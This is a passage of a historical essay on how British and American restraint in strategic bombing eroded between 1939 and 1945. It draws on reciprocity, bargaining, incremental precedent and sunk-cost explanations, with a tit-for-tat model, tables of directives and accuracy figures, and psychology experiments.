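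The ministers accepted that civilians might die as long as crews aimed at "suitable military objectives". They hoped that German bombers would leave the battlefield to attack Britain, and that German fighters would go home to defend the Ruhr. Hugh Dowding, who commanded Britain's fighters, supported attacking because he was convinced that Germany would eventually bomb indiscriminately anyway.

That night 99 bombers set out for targets scattered across the Ruhr. Only 24 crews claimed to have found theirs, and the raid did not draw the German air force away from France. Time's *World War*, a report from that month, instead described oil tanks destroyed in Hamburg and Bremen and havoc along 200 miles of the Rhineland. It said such attacks invited retaliation, but that the British "knew they would soon be bombed anyhow". Churchill had the Ministry of Information publicize German air attacks that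 killed civilians in France and the Low Countries, and say nothing about British retaliation.

The rules then loosened quickly. On 4 June the Air Ministry withdrew its instructions of August 1939 and allowed attacks on military targets "in the widest sense", including factories, shipyards and power stations. It now accepted that such attacks would kill civilians, but still told crews to avoid "undue loss of civil life". Crews that could not identify the target had to bring their bombs home or jettison them safely. From July pilots could choose another military or industrial target if they couldn't find the assigned one. Charles Portal, the head of Bomber Command, reminded the ministry that many bombs would "inevitably miss the actual target".

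### London and Berlin

According to Richards in *The Rationale behind the Blitz*, German bombers had been attacking British towns at night since 18 June and came over on all but four nights in July. The Germans treated London differently. In his directive of 1 August, Hitler ordered his air force to defeat the RAF but reserved for himself any decision to carry out terror attacks as reprisals.

On the night of 24 August, German crews looking for targets east of London bombed the city itself, destroying homes and killing residents. Lock's *The Battle of Britain* calls this an accident. Churchill thought it was deliberate and ordered an immediate reprisal against Berlin, despite the air staff's reluctance, according to Histclo's *RAF Retalitory Berlin Raid (August 25-26, 1940)*, an amateur history page. Cloud covered Berlin during the raid the next night, and the only bombs that fell within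 the city destroyed a wooden summer house and slightly injured two people. A raid three nights later killed several Berliners.

In a speech on 4 September, Hitler said he had waited three months for the British to stop their night raids, and threatened to erase their cities. Three days later hundreds of bombers attacked London, killing more than 400 people in a day and a night. This began the Blitz, the German night campaign against British cities. By June 1941 it had killed around 43,000 people, more than ten times as many as British bombs killed in Germany over the same months.

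Each side thought its own crews were attacking military or economic targets while the other's were terrorizing civilians. The RAF at first dismissed the Blitz as a mistake because it considered indiscriminate attacks on cities wasteful. Its analysts later concluded that the German crews had been targeting ports, food supplies and aircraft factories. Overy notes that German commanders would have agreed that indiscriminate attacks were wasteful.

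### Coventry and Mannheim

In September 1940 Bomber Command stopped requiring crews to bring unused bombs home and told them to drop the bombs on anything worth bombing. A directive of 30 October went further, ordering the force to attack German morale by causing "heavy material destruction in large towns".

The official history, *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (Collier, 1957), dates a new phase of the Blitz from 14 November, when German bombers turned from London towards industry and communications elsewhere. That night about 450 of them attacked Coventry, a center of aircraft and engine production. Their orders named factories, but incendiaries also burned out the medieval center, and about 570 people died. German propaganda called the raid a reprisal for a British attack on Munich six days earlier, on a Nazi anniversary. The British came to see Coventry as a symbol of the deliberate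 destruction of a city.

In December the War Cabinet approved retaliation in kind. On the night of 16 December, 134 British bombers set out to bomb Mannheim. The leading crews carried incendiaries to light fires in the center of the town, and the rest were to bomb the fires. Earlier orders had at least named a factory or rail yard, but this time the target was the town itself. The directive that made area bombing Bomber Command's main task came fourteen months later, in 1942. The first fires at Mannheim were off target, and the bombing was scattered and killed 34 people.

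### How reciprocity can destroy restraint

The threat of retaliation deters a breach, but reciprocity also turns a mistake into a reason to attack. Suppose two air forces, A and B, have the payoffs used earlier and both follow tit for tat, each copying what it believes the other did in the last round. In the first round below, both show restraint, but B mistakes a stray bomb for a deliberate attack.

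| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps | Keeps, but misreads A | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Keeps | Breaks | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Breaks | Keeps | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Keeps | Breaks | 0, 5 |

From the second round on, the sides take turns retaliating, and each averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 a round instead of 3. Neither side has decided to abandon restraint, and each can truthfully say it is responding to an attack.

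If mistakes keep happening, the average falls further. A misreading by either side turns joint restraint into alternating retaliation. If the side that was just attacked then fails to notice, it holds back and the feud ends. If the side that just attacked wrongly thinks it was attacked too, it attacks again while its rival retaliates, so both sides are attacking at once. One more misreading by either side returns them to alternating retaliation.

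When both kinds of error are equally likely, the two sides spend a quarter of their time in joint restraint, half in alternation and a quarter in joint breaking. Each side averages 3 in joint restraint, 2.5 in alternation and 1 in joint breaking, so the long-run average is 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25. Rarer errors lengthen each phase without changing that average, but they help in a war too short to reach it, because the first error is likely to come later.

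The bombing of 24 August comes closest to this model, because Churchill mistook a navigational error for a deliberate attack. In the case of Freiburg, however, German leaders knew or could have known whose bombs had fallen, and lied. Both governments also planned to do more than copy the other side's actions. Germany threatened fivefold retaliation after Freiburg, and the British condition of October 1939 included no provision for returning to restraint. In the model, a side that retaliates resumes restraint as soon as its rival does, but neither air force offered to do so after September 1940.

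### Bargaining without a clear line

The political scientist George Quester (1963), in *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe*, pointed out that the restraints on bombing lasted unexpectedly long, and attributed them to bargaining. Governments can bargain without talking. Each spares the other's cities so that its own are spared, and its choice of targets shows how far it means to go. A reprisal can be part of the bargain if the other side understands it as a penalty for one act and sees how to avoid another reprisal.

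On this account, restraint failed because the two sides disagreed about the rule and had trouble judging each other's intent. German commanders considered bombing legitimate when it helped an army take a defended city, which covered Warsaw and Rotterdam. British commanders considered it legitimate when crews aimed at a military or industrial target, however far from the front, which covered the Ruhr. Each side could therefore consider its own raids lawful and the other's a breach. At night, people on the ground could not tell a crew that had missed a refinery by several miles from one that was aiming at a suburb.

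The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some limits survive such confusion. Rivals who can't negotiate tend to settle on a line that stands out to both, because each can expect the other to notice it. His example was poison gas. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas allowing some gas raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, with no obvious place to stop.

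The pledges of 1939 limited bombing to military objectives, a boundary that was hard to see. In practice, much of the restraint came from more visible limits. During the quiet months, each air force stayed away from the other country's mainland cities, and anyone could have seen a breach. London remained off limits to German crews for months after that, and Berlin to British ones. Once these limits had gone, nothing as obvious separated an attack on a factory from an attack on the town around it. This pattern fits Schelling's argument well, but one would also expect it if both governments were putting off the attacks most likely to bring reprisals.

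Bargaining also requires each side to want to avoid what the other threatens. In May 1940 British ministers hoped that German bombers would attack Britain, because this would relieve the armies in France. The threat of retaliation had helped to hold Britain back all winter, but for that short period it became an argument for bombing Germany.

### Retaliation as a reason and as a justification

Overy argues that Britain decided to bomb Germany because of the crisis in France. The raid on München Gladbach came three days before the German bombing of Rotterdam, and he found no mention of Rotterdam in the cabinet discussions about starting to bomb Germany. An essay on German doctrine in *Airpower in 20th Century* also attributes the decision to Britain's worsening military position, and notes that the concept was much older. Many accounts instead treat the British bombing as an answer to German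 attacks, including the timeline in *The Blitz Companion*, which lists "RAF reprisal raids on Germany" from 1940 to 1942.

British planners wanted to bomb the Ruhr because they expected it to help win the war. An October 1939 War Cabinet paper called the Ruhr Germany's weakest spot, said its people might crack under intensive attack and accepted "a heavy casualty roll among civilians". On 8 May 1940, two days before the German invasion, Portal urged Newall to save the bombers for German industry instead of using them to support the army. The evidence for expecting such bombing to work was thin, since the planners' estimates assumed that bombs dropped from high altitude would miss by an average of 300 yards, a figure no one had tested in combat.

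The change of prime minister and the German breakthrough explain the timing of Britain's decision to abandon restraint much better than reciprocity does. A defender of reciprocity can answer that Germany had already broken the rules in Poland, and that the promise to Roosevelt depended on the conduct of all opponents. On that reading, Britain was free to act from September 1939, yet it waited eight months. Germany's conduct in Poland did make the decision easier to defend, and Churchill used it for that purpose.

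The German bombing is also hard to describe as simple retaliation. Hitler did not carry out the fivefold threat in May, when British bombs were falling on the Ruhr. Hoch notes that a later German communiqué dated the start of reprisals to 8 August. In a diary entry of 7 August, quoted by HistoryNet, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels anticipated a first "taste test" for London, with the pressure rising in steps to see how Britain reacted. If the entry reflects real plans, the idea of bombing London came before the raid on Berlin, which gave Hitler an occasion and perhaps a date. Overy thinks that the Blitz might have come anyway, but that British cities might have escaped the worst of it if the RAF had not bombed Germany that summer.

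Reciprocity explains several steps better than strategy does. In March 1940 the RAF bombed Sylt, although it wanted to bomb the Ruhr. In August it bombed Berlin, at the limit of its range and for little military gain, one night after bombs fell on London. It modeled the Mannheim raid on what Germany had done to British towns. Reciprocity only partly explains the changes in British orders. Stephenson argues that German bombing of British civilians led Bomber Command to give its pilots ever wider discretion. The directive of 30 October, which followed seven weeks of raids on London, fits her argument, but the order of 4 June doesn't, because it came before the night raids on British towns had begun. The October directive also came two weeks before the Coventry raid, so that raid cannot have caused the turn towards attacking towns.

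The British public discussed bombing as a question of reprisals. Airminded's *A myth of the Blitz?* (2011) disputes the common belief that people in bombed cities had little desire for revenge, and describes a serious debate about whether German civilians should be targets. Nobody in that debate yet knew how inaccurate the RAF's bombing was. Philip Noel-Baker, who had condemned the bombing of Barcelona in Parliament in 1938, now approved of bombing Germany. Shortly after the Blitz began, he wrote in a newspaper that Hitler had smashed "every last remnant of the Laws of War" and that Britain was free to use any measures to stop him.

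## From factories to housing: British area bombing, 1941 to 1943

### Railways by moonlight

After the raid on the town of Mannheim in December 1940, the Air Ministry went back to specific targets in the first half of 1941, first oil plants and later railways. It treated whole towns mainly as targets for nights when crews could find nothing smaller.

Trenchard, long retired from the RAF, wanted to go further. In May 1941 he urged Churchill to attack German morale every night, even when only one bomber could fly. He expected to lose up to 70 percent of front-line aircraft in some months. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, agreed that civilian morale under air attack was Germany's most vulnerable point, but thought Bomber Command was still too small to exploit it.

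In the meantime, Air Ministry planners proposed to cut off the Ruhr's railways. They assumed that on a moonlit night bombs would miss by an average of 600 yards. If 120 bombers set out and 80 attacked, they would drop about 600 explosive bombs, about 100 of which would hit the rail yard. For the darker part of each month, the planners wanted a "Blitz" attack on "large working class and industrial areas in the towns".

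On 9 July 1941 the Air Ministry sent Bomber Command a directive listing nine railway targets for moonlit nights and six cities for other nights. The ministry chose the railway targets partly because they lay near industrial districts, which made them "suitably located for obtaining incidental effect" on workers' morale. In September 1939 British commanders had orders to consider sparing a target if an attack endangered the town around it, but less than two years later the ministry counted a target's closeness to a town as a reason to attack it.

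### The Butt Report

The railway plan depended on crews finding the Ruhr's rail yards. Lord Cherwell, a physicist who advised Churchill on science, doubted they could and had a civil servant named Butt check. Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground. Butt compared 633 photographs from June and July 1941 with the targets the crews believed they had attacked, and read the crews' reports. He delivered his results on 18 August.

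| Aircraft whose crews reported an attack | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Over French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Over Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Over the Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| No moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews that Butt counted as within five miles of the target had probably bombed open country. About a third of the aircraft that set out never reported an attack. Of all the aircraft that set out, only about two in nine (1/3 × 2/3) came within five miles.

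Bomber Command's officers disputed the figures. The photographs came from about a tenth of the sorties, in two months of poor weather, and one senior officer suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led the force, thought the commanders chose their best crews. Butt himself noted that crews had taken nearly half the pictures at some time other than the bombing. These objections could explain some error, but hardly the difference between five miles and 600 yards. Charles Portal, by now chief of the air staff, thought the numbers might be "wide of the mark" but called night navigation perhaps the RAF's greatest operational problem.

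The 1939 orders had called it illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target the crew could not locate. Given Butt's findings, following that rule would have meant stopping most raids on the Ruhr until navigation improved. The Air Ministry instead looked for targets crews could find.

### Coventry as a yardstick

In September 1941 the planners began basing their estimates on what German bombers had done to British towns, rather than on how far bombs would miss. They compiled an "index of activity", which reflected production lost to damage, water and power cuts, and absent workers. They estimated that the Coventry raid had dropped one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. Coventry's index fell by 63 percent and took 35 days to recover. They supposed that a fourth or fifth raid on this scale, before the town had recovered, would reduce activity to zero, and that a sixth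 would leave it beyond recovery.

The planners applied this to 43 German towns with 15 million people:

- One ton per 800 people is 18,750 tons for each round of attacks, and they wanted one round a month.
- If only a quarter of the bombers found their town, the force had to carry 75,000 tons a month.
- At three tons an aircraft and 100 sorties a squadron, that required 250 squadrons, or 4,000 heavy bombers.

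Portal told Churchill on 25 September that with 4,000 bombers he could break Germany in six months. Churchill answered that the effects of bombing had so far been "greatly exaggerated" and that German raids had strengthened the British people. Only a quarter of British bombs were hitting their targets, he said, so perfect accuracy would be worth as much as quadrupling the force. He still agreed to keep building the force on the largest possible scale.

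The campaign shrank that winter. On the night of 7 November, 37 of 400 aircraft failed to return, including an eighth of those sent to Berlin. The Air Ministry then ordered Bomber Command to conserve its strength.

### The directive of 14 February 1942

The Air Ministry lifted that restriction three months later. It had high hopes for Gee, a radio system that let a navigator work out an aircraft's position using signals from Britain. Gee reached as far as the Ruhr, and the Air Ministry expected the Germans to counter it within six months.

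The new directive made "the morale of the enemy civil population", and of industrial workers in particular, the primary object of operations. It listed Essen, Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne as the main targets, with the industry that made each town important. Portal worried that his officers would misread these notes on industry, so on 15 February he wrote that the aiming points were to be "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories".

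*Area bombing*, a documentary text on a Second World War history site, notes that the British government would have considered this instruction illegal before the war. Chamberlain's first principle of 1938 was that international law forbade deliberate attacks on civilians. In the new directive, the Air Ministry wrote of attacking civilians' morale, not of killing them, but crews could hardly do one without the other.

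Harris took command a week after Portal's note, and many people have since blamed him for the policy. The historian and retired air commodore Peter Gray, in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, calls this a misconception and describes the move to area bombing as incremental. No single meeting decided the policy either. In 1941 the cabinet's Defence Committee had accepted the principle of bombing towns, but it never ruled on the new policy. A month after the directive went out, the deputies of the Chiefs of Staff had still not officially seen it.

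### Cherwell's arithmetic

By March 1942 the bombing campaign had powerful critics. The navy wanted long-range bombers to hunt submarines in the Atlantic. In Parliament Stafford Cripps, a new minister, said that Britain had adopted the policy when it was fighting alone, and that the government was reviewing it now that the Soviet Union and the United States were allies. Cherwell sent Churchill a defense of the campaign on 30 March:

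1. In Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, one ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost, carrying three tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in all.
3. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. They would carry 10,000 × 40 = 400,000 tons.
4. If half of that landed on built-up areas, 200,000 tons would make between 20 and 40 million people homeless.
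5. Some 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, so most of them would lose their homes.

Cherwell believed that people minded losing their house more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and he thought British bombers could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. He wrote that this would "break the spirit of the people". Defense Media Network, a military affairs site, reports that he proposed bombing working-class neighborhoods, but his minute mentions only built-up areas. Air Ministry planners had used the working-class wording a year earlier.

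The chemist Henry Tizard, another government scientific adviser, checked Cherwell's numbers in April. He thought that aircraft factories would meet only 85 percent of their production program and that some bombers would be sent to support the navy. He also noted that if every bomber was lost after 14 missions, Britain's bomber force would be no larger in mid-1943 than it already was. He assumed half the tonnage Cherwell had, and expected a quarter of that to land on built-up areas.

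| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons carried | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tons on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, at 100 to 200 a ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

Cherwell's multiplication also ignored that some bombs would hit houses already destroyed. If bombs fall at random across the 58 towns and each ton would make 100 people homeless on untouched ground, the share made homeless by 200,000 tons is 1 − e^(−20/22), or about 60 percent, rather than the 91 percent that multiplication gives. At 200 people a ton, the share is about 84 percent rather than everyone. This overlap lowers the estimate less than Tizard's corrections, which cut it to a quarter.

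Like Tizard, Patrick Blackett, a physicist who worked for the navy, thought Cherwell's estimate of destroyed houses was much too high, by a factor of six according to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961). There was even less support for the claim that destroying homes would break morale. The scientists who had surveyed Hull and Birmingham reported in April that raids on that scale had not broken morale in either city.

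Cherwell conceded much of the arithmetic to Tizard. He said he had used the round figure of 10,000 bombers partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble" of calculating, and that the effect would be catastrophic even on Tizard's figures. Tizard had already granted that such bombing would be "most damaging", but doubted it would be decisive. He did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy, but feared that Britain would lose the war at sea while pursuing it with too small a force. Inside the Air Ministry, Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would be enough to do decisive damage to Germany. That was five times the tonnage Tizard expected to land on the towns by mid-1943.

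The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to settle the question. He reported in May that there was "every reason to hope for good results" from sustained bombing, but that it would not win the war by itself. He could not say what German bombing had done to British production or morale, so he had no baseline for judging the campaign's prospects.

### From Lübeck to Hamburg

Harris had already tried the method. On the night of 28 March, two days before Cherwell wrote to Churchill, 234 bombers dropped 300 tons of bombs on the Baltic port of Lübeck, according to Defense Media Network. They killed about 320 people. Lübeck had little industrial importance, and it was targeted largely because its old center, full of timber, would burn easily.

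Most towns were harder to hit. The Canadian official history records that April's raids on Essen, Dortmund, Cologne and Hamburg went as badly as earlier ones, and that the crews' photographs rarely showed the target. To demonstrate what a large force could do, Harris added training units to his squadrons and sent 1,047 aircraft to Cologne on the night of 30 May, according to the Bomber Command Museum Archives. They dropped about 1,450 tons of bombs, killed about 470 people and made 45,000 homeless, or about 31 for every ton dropped. Cherwell's figures implied 50 to 100 per ton, assuming half the bombs missed the town.

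In January 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt met at Casablanca, and their military chiefs issued a directive for a joint bombing offensive. It called for destroying Germany's military, industrial and economic system and undermining its people's morale until they could no longer resist. It listed priorities, beginning with submarine yards and aircraft factories. American commanders could read it as an order to bomb factories by day, while Harris could go on bombing cities by night.

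By then Bomber Command had more four-engined bombers, better radio aids, and specialist crews who marked the target for the rest. Between 24 July and 3 August 1943 it attacked Hamburg on four nights, flying some 3,000 sorties and dropping 8,300 tons of bombs. Crews also dropped strips of foil that blinded German radar. On the second night, after hot, dry weather, fires in the crowded workers' districts east of the center merged into a firestorm, a single blaze that sucked in air with the force of a hurricane. Many people died of heat or carbon monoxide in their shelters. The four raids killed about 37,000 people, nearly as many as the entire Blitz had killed in Britain.

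They also destroyed more than 200,000 homes, about half of the city's total, and some 900,000 people fled. At least 24 homes were destroyed for every ton dropped, within the range of 20 to 40 that Cherwell had estimated from the bombing of British towns. His estimate of physical damage was too high for 1942 but about right for the week of the Hamburg raids in 1943. His prediction about morale was wrong. Germany did not surrender, and Hamburg's factories recovered most of their output within five months.

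### One order after another

Set side by side, Britain's orders moved a long way in small steps.

| Date | What crews could attack | How the orders treated nearby civilians |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Listed military targets, excluding factories | Avoid killing them where possible |
| June 1940 | Military targets "in the widest sense", including factories | Avoid "undue" loss of life |
| October 1940 | Large towns, among other targets | Attack their morale through destruction |
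| July 1941 | Rail yards by moonlight, towns on other nights | Effect on morale is a benefit |
| February 1942 | Built-up areas | Morale is the primary object |

Incremental precedent would explain this if officials judged each order by the one before it, and some of the evidence fits. When Portal clarified the aiming points in 1942, he compared them with the dockyards and factories on the existing target lists, not with the promise to Roosevelt. Cherwell and Tizard disputed how many houses Britain could destroy and whether the bombers would do more good at sea. By then planners measured raids against Coventry, so a raid that matched a German one counted as normal. Precedent and reciprocity worked together here because the baseline was now what the enemy had already done. In *Morality of British area bombing*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Tami Biddle describes the Mannheim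 raid both as an admission that "this is all we can do" and as retaliation in kind against Germany.

Other evidence fits the idea of a simple slide less well. After October 1940 the Air Ministry moved back towards oil plants and railways, and gave them up only after Butt had shown that crews couldn't find them. Senior officers had also expected to end up bombing cities and accepted it, so they did not slide into it unawares. Gray quotes J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official and lawyer who helped draft the 1923 rules, writing between the wars that "the cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down". In September 1938 the Air Ministry restricted its crews to unmistakably military targets, but its chief of staff did not expect the restriction to last long.

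The RAF had not forgotten the old distinction between military objectives and towns. In October 1942 it told its crews to observe strict limits when bombing occupied countries such as France. John Slessor, one of Portal's deputies, added that these limits did not apply to German, Italian and Japanese territory, because the enemy had adopted unrestricted air warfare. Precedent therefore does less to explain why Britain moved toward area bombing than why each order seemed like a modest change and why nobody had to defend the whole shift at once.

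### Laboratory evidence on gradual erosion

Psychologists have tested whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, paid people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies. They earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found the estimate more than 10 percent off. The jars always held about $10. For half of the 76 participants in the first experiment, the estimates jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent and the abrupt group 24 percent.

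In a second experiment with 74 people, the gradual group again approved more of the inflated estimates, 43 percent against 12 percent in the other group. Its members then estimated the money themselves and guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. If that result were sound, it would suggest that a slow drift changes what people believe as well as what they tolerate.

The paper is probably not sound, and Bazerman no longer stands by it. He took part in a direct replication that did not confirm the original results, as he wrote in February 2025 on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a Many Co-Authors web page about where the paper's data came from. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

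David Welsh and colleagues (2015) studied people's own cheating rather than their tolerance of cheating by others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. The researchers attributed this to rationalization. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* gives examples such as "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it", thoughts that make a slightly worse act easier the next time.

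Experiments on bribery, however, suggest that people are more likely to offer a large bribe outright than to work up to it. In one described in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for public contracts. Some could first treat an official to a banquet and later offer a private vacation. Others could offer the vacation at once, and their odds of offering it were 4.82 times higher. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports the same pattern across four experiments. After a small bribe, people may realize where they are heading, or may have enough of an advantage that they don't need a large one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed, since some people make up for a first lapse by behaving better.

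These experiments give only weak evidence that people's moral sense fades as they depart from a norm step by step, and they leave out much of what happens in a ministry. Their participants acted alone for about an hour. An air staff keeps files, drafts new orders from old ones and replaces its officers, so a departure can become the starting point for people who never decided on it, even if no one's moral sense has faded.

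### Sunk cost, or the only weapon available

Britain committed itself to heavy bombers before it knew whether they could find their targets. On 31 July 1941 the Chiefs of Staff gave them first priority in production once the country's own security needs were met. Butt's report on bombing accuracy came less than three weeks later. When Churchill then questioned the plan for 4,000 bombers, Portal reminded him that Britain had organized its production around this strategy and was "deeply committed to it". In February 1942 the Air Staff reassured its delegation in Washington that nobody could now reverse the policy without disrupting the whole war production program.

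These arguments are partly about the future, though they sound like sunk-cost reasoning. A country at war that retools a bomber factory to make something else loses time and output it cannot spare.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) reports the best-known experiment on why people invest more in a failing course of action. Staw had 240 business students act as executives of a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research, while the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told some that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and asked everyone to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. Each of the other three groups gave it an average of less than $10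 million.

All four groups faced the same $10 million of past spending, so the money alone cannot explain the difference. Staw attributed it to people trying to justify their own decisions. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) came closer to isolating the effect of money already spent. A university theater gave discounts to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers, and those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. A later meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012), found that sunk costs and personal responsibility both tend to increase commitment to a failing course of action. The evidence for this mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence for the slippery slope.

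Portal expected the Americans to follow this pattern. In September 1942 he predicted that if their daylight bombers suffered heavy losses with five or six groups, their commanders would "merely say that the job requires 15 or 20 Groups". By the time they had 20, he wrote, they would probably have committed themselves to 40 or 50. Portal had done much the same a year earlier, when he responded to news that his own bombers were missing their targets by asking for 4,000 bombers.

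The rival explanation is that Britain had no other way to attack Germany itself. Its army had left France in 1940 and could not return alone. Archibald Sinclair, now the air minister, told Parliament in March 1942 that bomber crews were "the only force" that could strike at the heart of Germany that year. The political scientist Alexander Downes, cited in Alexandra Baker's study of the norm against strategic bombing, argues that states attack civilians when they are desperate to win and to reduce their own losses, or want to seize territory. Britain in 1941 fits the first description.

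Both explanations predict that Britain would keep bombing after the Butt Report. But if sunk cost was the cause, the campaign's backers should have been keener to continue than outsiders with the same information, and failure should have made them keener still. If Britain kept bombing because it had no alternative, those outsiders should have agreed with the backers, and support should have fallen once other uses for the bombers appeared.

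Singleton comes closest to the outsider in Staw's experiment. He had no stake in the campaign and still thought it worth continuing, although he did not think it could win the war alone. The decision to conserve aircraft after the losses of November 1941 also counts against the simple explanation that failure led to escalation. So does the fact that Churchill, who had backed the bombers since 1940, became more doubtful when he saw the evidence.

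The new alliances are a less clear test. Support for bombing did not fall after the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war, but no Western army was ready to invade Germany, and helping the Soviet front became another argument for bombing. Bombers could also be used in the Atlantic, and in 1942 Bomber Command gave up six squadrons for that purpose. The Air Staff resisted giving up more, arguing that the aircraft would need months of refitting with radar before they could find submarines. The objection was reasonable, but it was also convenient for an institution built around bombing Germany.

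On this evidence, Britain kept bombing because it lacked alternatives. Commitment to past choices more plausibly explains why forecasts such as Portal's promise to break Germany in six months were so confident. Neither Tizard nor Singleton shared that confidence. A stronger test would be how the same commanders behaved once their crews could reliably hit oil plants and rail yards at night, because the force then had an alternative to attacking whole towns.

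## From precision bombing to burning cities, 1943 to 1945

*Sifting Dresden's Ashes*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that by 1944 Bomber Command's crews could hit rail yards and synthetic oil plants at night. This gave the command an alternative to bombing cities that it had lacked in 1942. Portal, who had once asked for 4,000 bombers to break Germany by attacking its towns, now urged Harris to attack oil plants whenever the weather allowed. Harris bombed other targets when ordered to, but he considered the destruction of more than 60 cities the heart of the campaign. Cloud often left him little choice but to bomb cities. Still, commitment to an earlier decision explains Harris's conduct in these months better than it explains Portal's.

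American air commanders had rejected area bombing before they entered the war. By August 1945 they had burned more than sixty Japanese cities.

### A doctrine built on accuracy

American airmen had not always objected to attacking civilians. In *'The most humane of all weapons'*, Goddard and Larkin (2023) analyzed 79 newspaper and law journal articles on air power from the 1920s and early 1930s and found the moral arguments almost evenly divided. Critics, including many army and navy officers, wanted bombers to spare civilians. Airmen such as Billy Mitchell replied that intimidating civilians would shorten wars and so make them more humane.

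In the mid-1930s, officers at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama developed a new plan to paralyze an enemy's economy by destroying a few vital points, such as oil plants and ball-bearing factories. The B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight made this look feasible, and the plan gave airmen a mission of their own that critics could not easily call immoral. Some airmen cared about civilians, but others, like the instructor Harold George, preferred industrial targets because they expected better results.

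Precision bombing still required many bombs. One air commander estimated in 1941 that destroying a set of canal locks would take nine hits, which would require more than 120 bombers and 1,000 bombs. In 1943 the average error was 1,200 feet, according to Air Force Magazine (2008).

Daylight bombing also cost many American lives. In one raid on Schweinfurt, German defenders shot down or damaged 198 of 291 bombers. Goddard and Larkin see the willingness to accept such losses as a sign that commanders took their doctrine seriously. Accepting the losses does show commitment to the method, but commanders may have been committed to it because they wanted to spare civilians, win the war sooner or strengthen the case for an independent air force.

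### Bombing through cloud

The Norden bombsight was useless when the bombardier couldn't see the target. In September 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in Britain, obtained four British radar sets that could find a city through cloud but couldn't pick out a factory. One or two aircraft with radar led 100 or more others, which dropped their bombs on the leaders' markers.

*American Bombardment Policy against Germany, 1942–1945* (Davis, 2003) reports that on 27 September 1943 the Eighth Air Force dropped 506 tons of bombs through solid cloud on a target its records list as the "city of Emden". This was the first raid it had ordered on a city, and it averaged more than one such raid a week from then until the end of the war. Its commanders also began loading far more incendiaries.

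Crews needed secondary targets to bomb when they could not attack the main one. Within weeks, the orders gave them more latitude over these targets, provided the bombers stayed with their fighter escort.

| Date | Secondary targets allowed |
|---|---|
| 18 October 1943 | Any German city that crews could bomb by sight |
| 30 October 1943 | Any German city |
| 30 November 1943 | Any "industrial city" positively identified in Germany |
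| Around the end of 1943 | Any city positively identified as German |

Davis attributes the shift to area bombing to tactics and equipment, though these changes look like incremental precedent. Each change let crews bomb on cloudy days without anyone having to argue that burning cities was right.

In July 1944 Frederick Anderson, the deputy for operations at American strategic air headquarters in Europe, issued a memo denying any intention of area bombing. In the same memo he authorized attacks through cloud on rail yards "whether or not they are located in German cities". The number of city raids in the Eighth Air Force's records then fell sharply, but much of the apparent decline came from labeling raids differently. Known city raids always involved more than 100 bombers, and most used radar and carried over 20 percent incendiaries. Davis found 82 more raids that fit this description, 70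 of them after Anderson's memo.

Conrad Crane, another historian of American bombing, thinks radar bombing was more accurate and sees less area bombing in the record. But the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives the Eighth's probable error on blind missions as about two miles, so half the bombs fell farther than that from the target. A circle of that radius covers about 12.6 square miles, while the center of Dresden covered no more than eight. In heavy cloud that winter, 42 percent of the bombs fell more than five miles from the target.

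In October 1944 the Eighth Air Force told its crews not to attack any German town without a military objective in or beside it. But a railway line or a bridge counted, and the Eighth noted in the same instructions that towns large enough to show up on radar generally contained many such objectives. According to Davis, almost every German town of more than 50,000 people met this condition.

### Berlin, Dresden and Clarion

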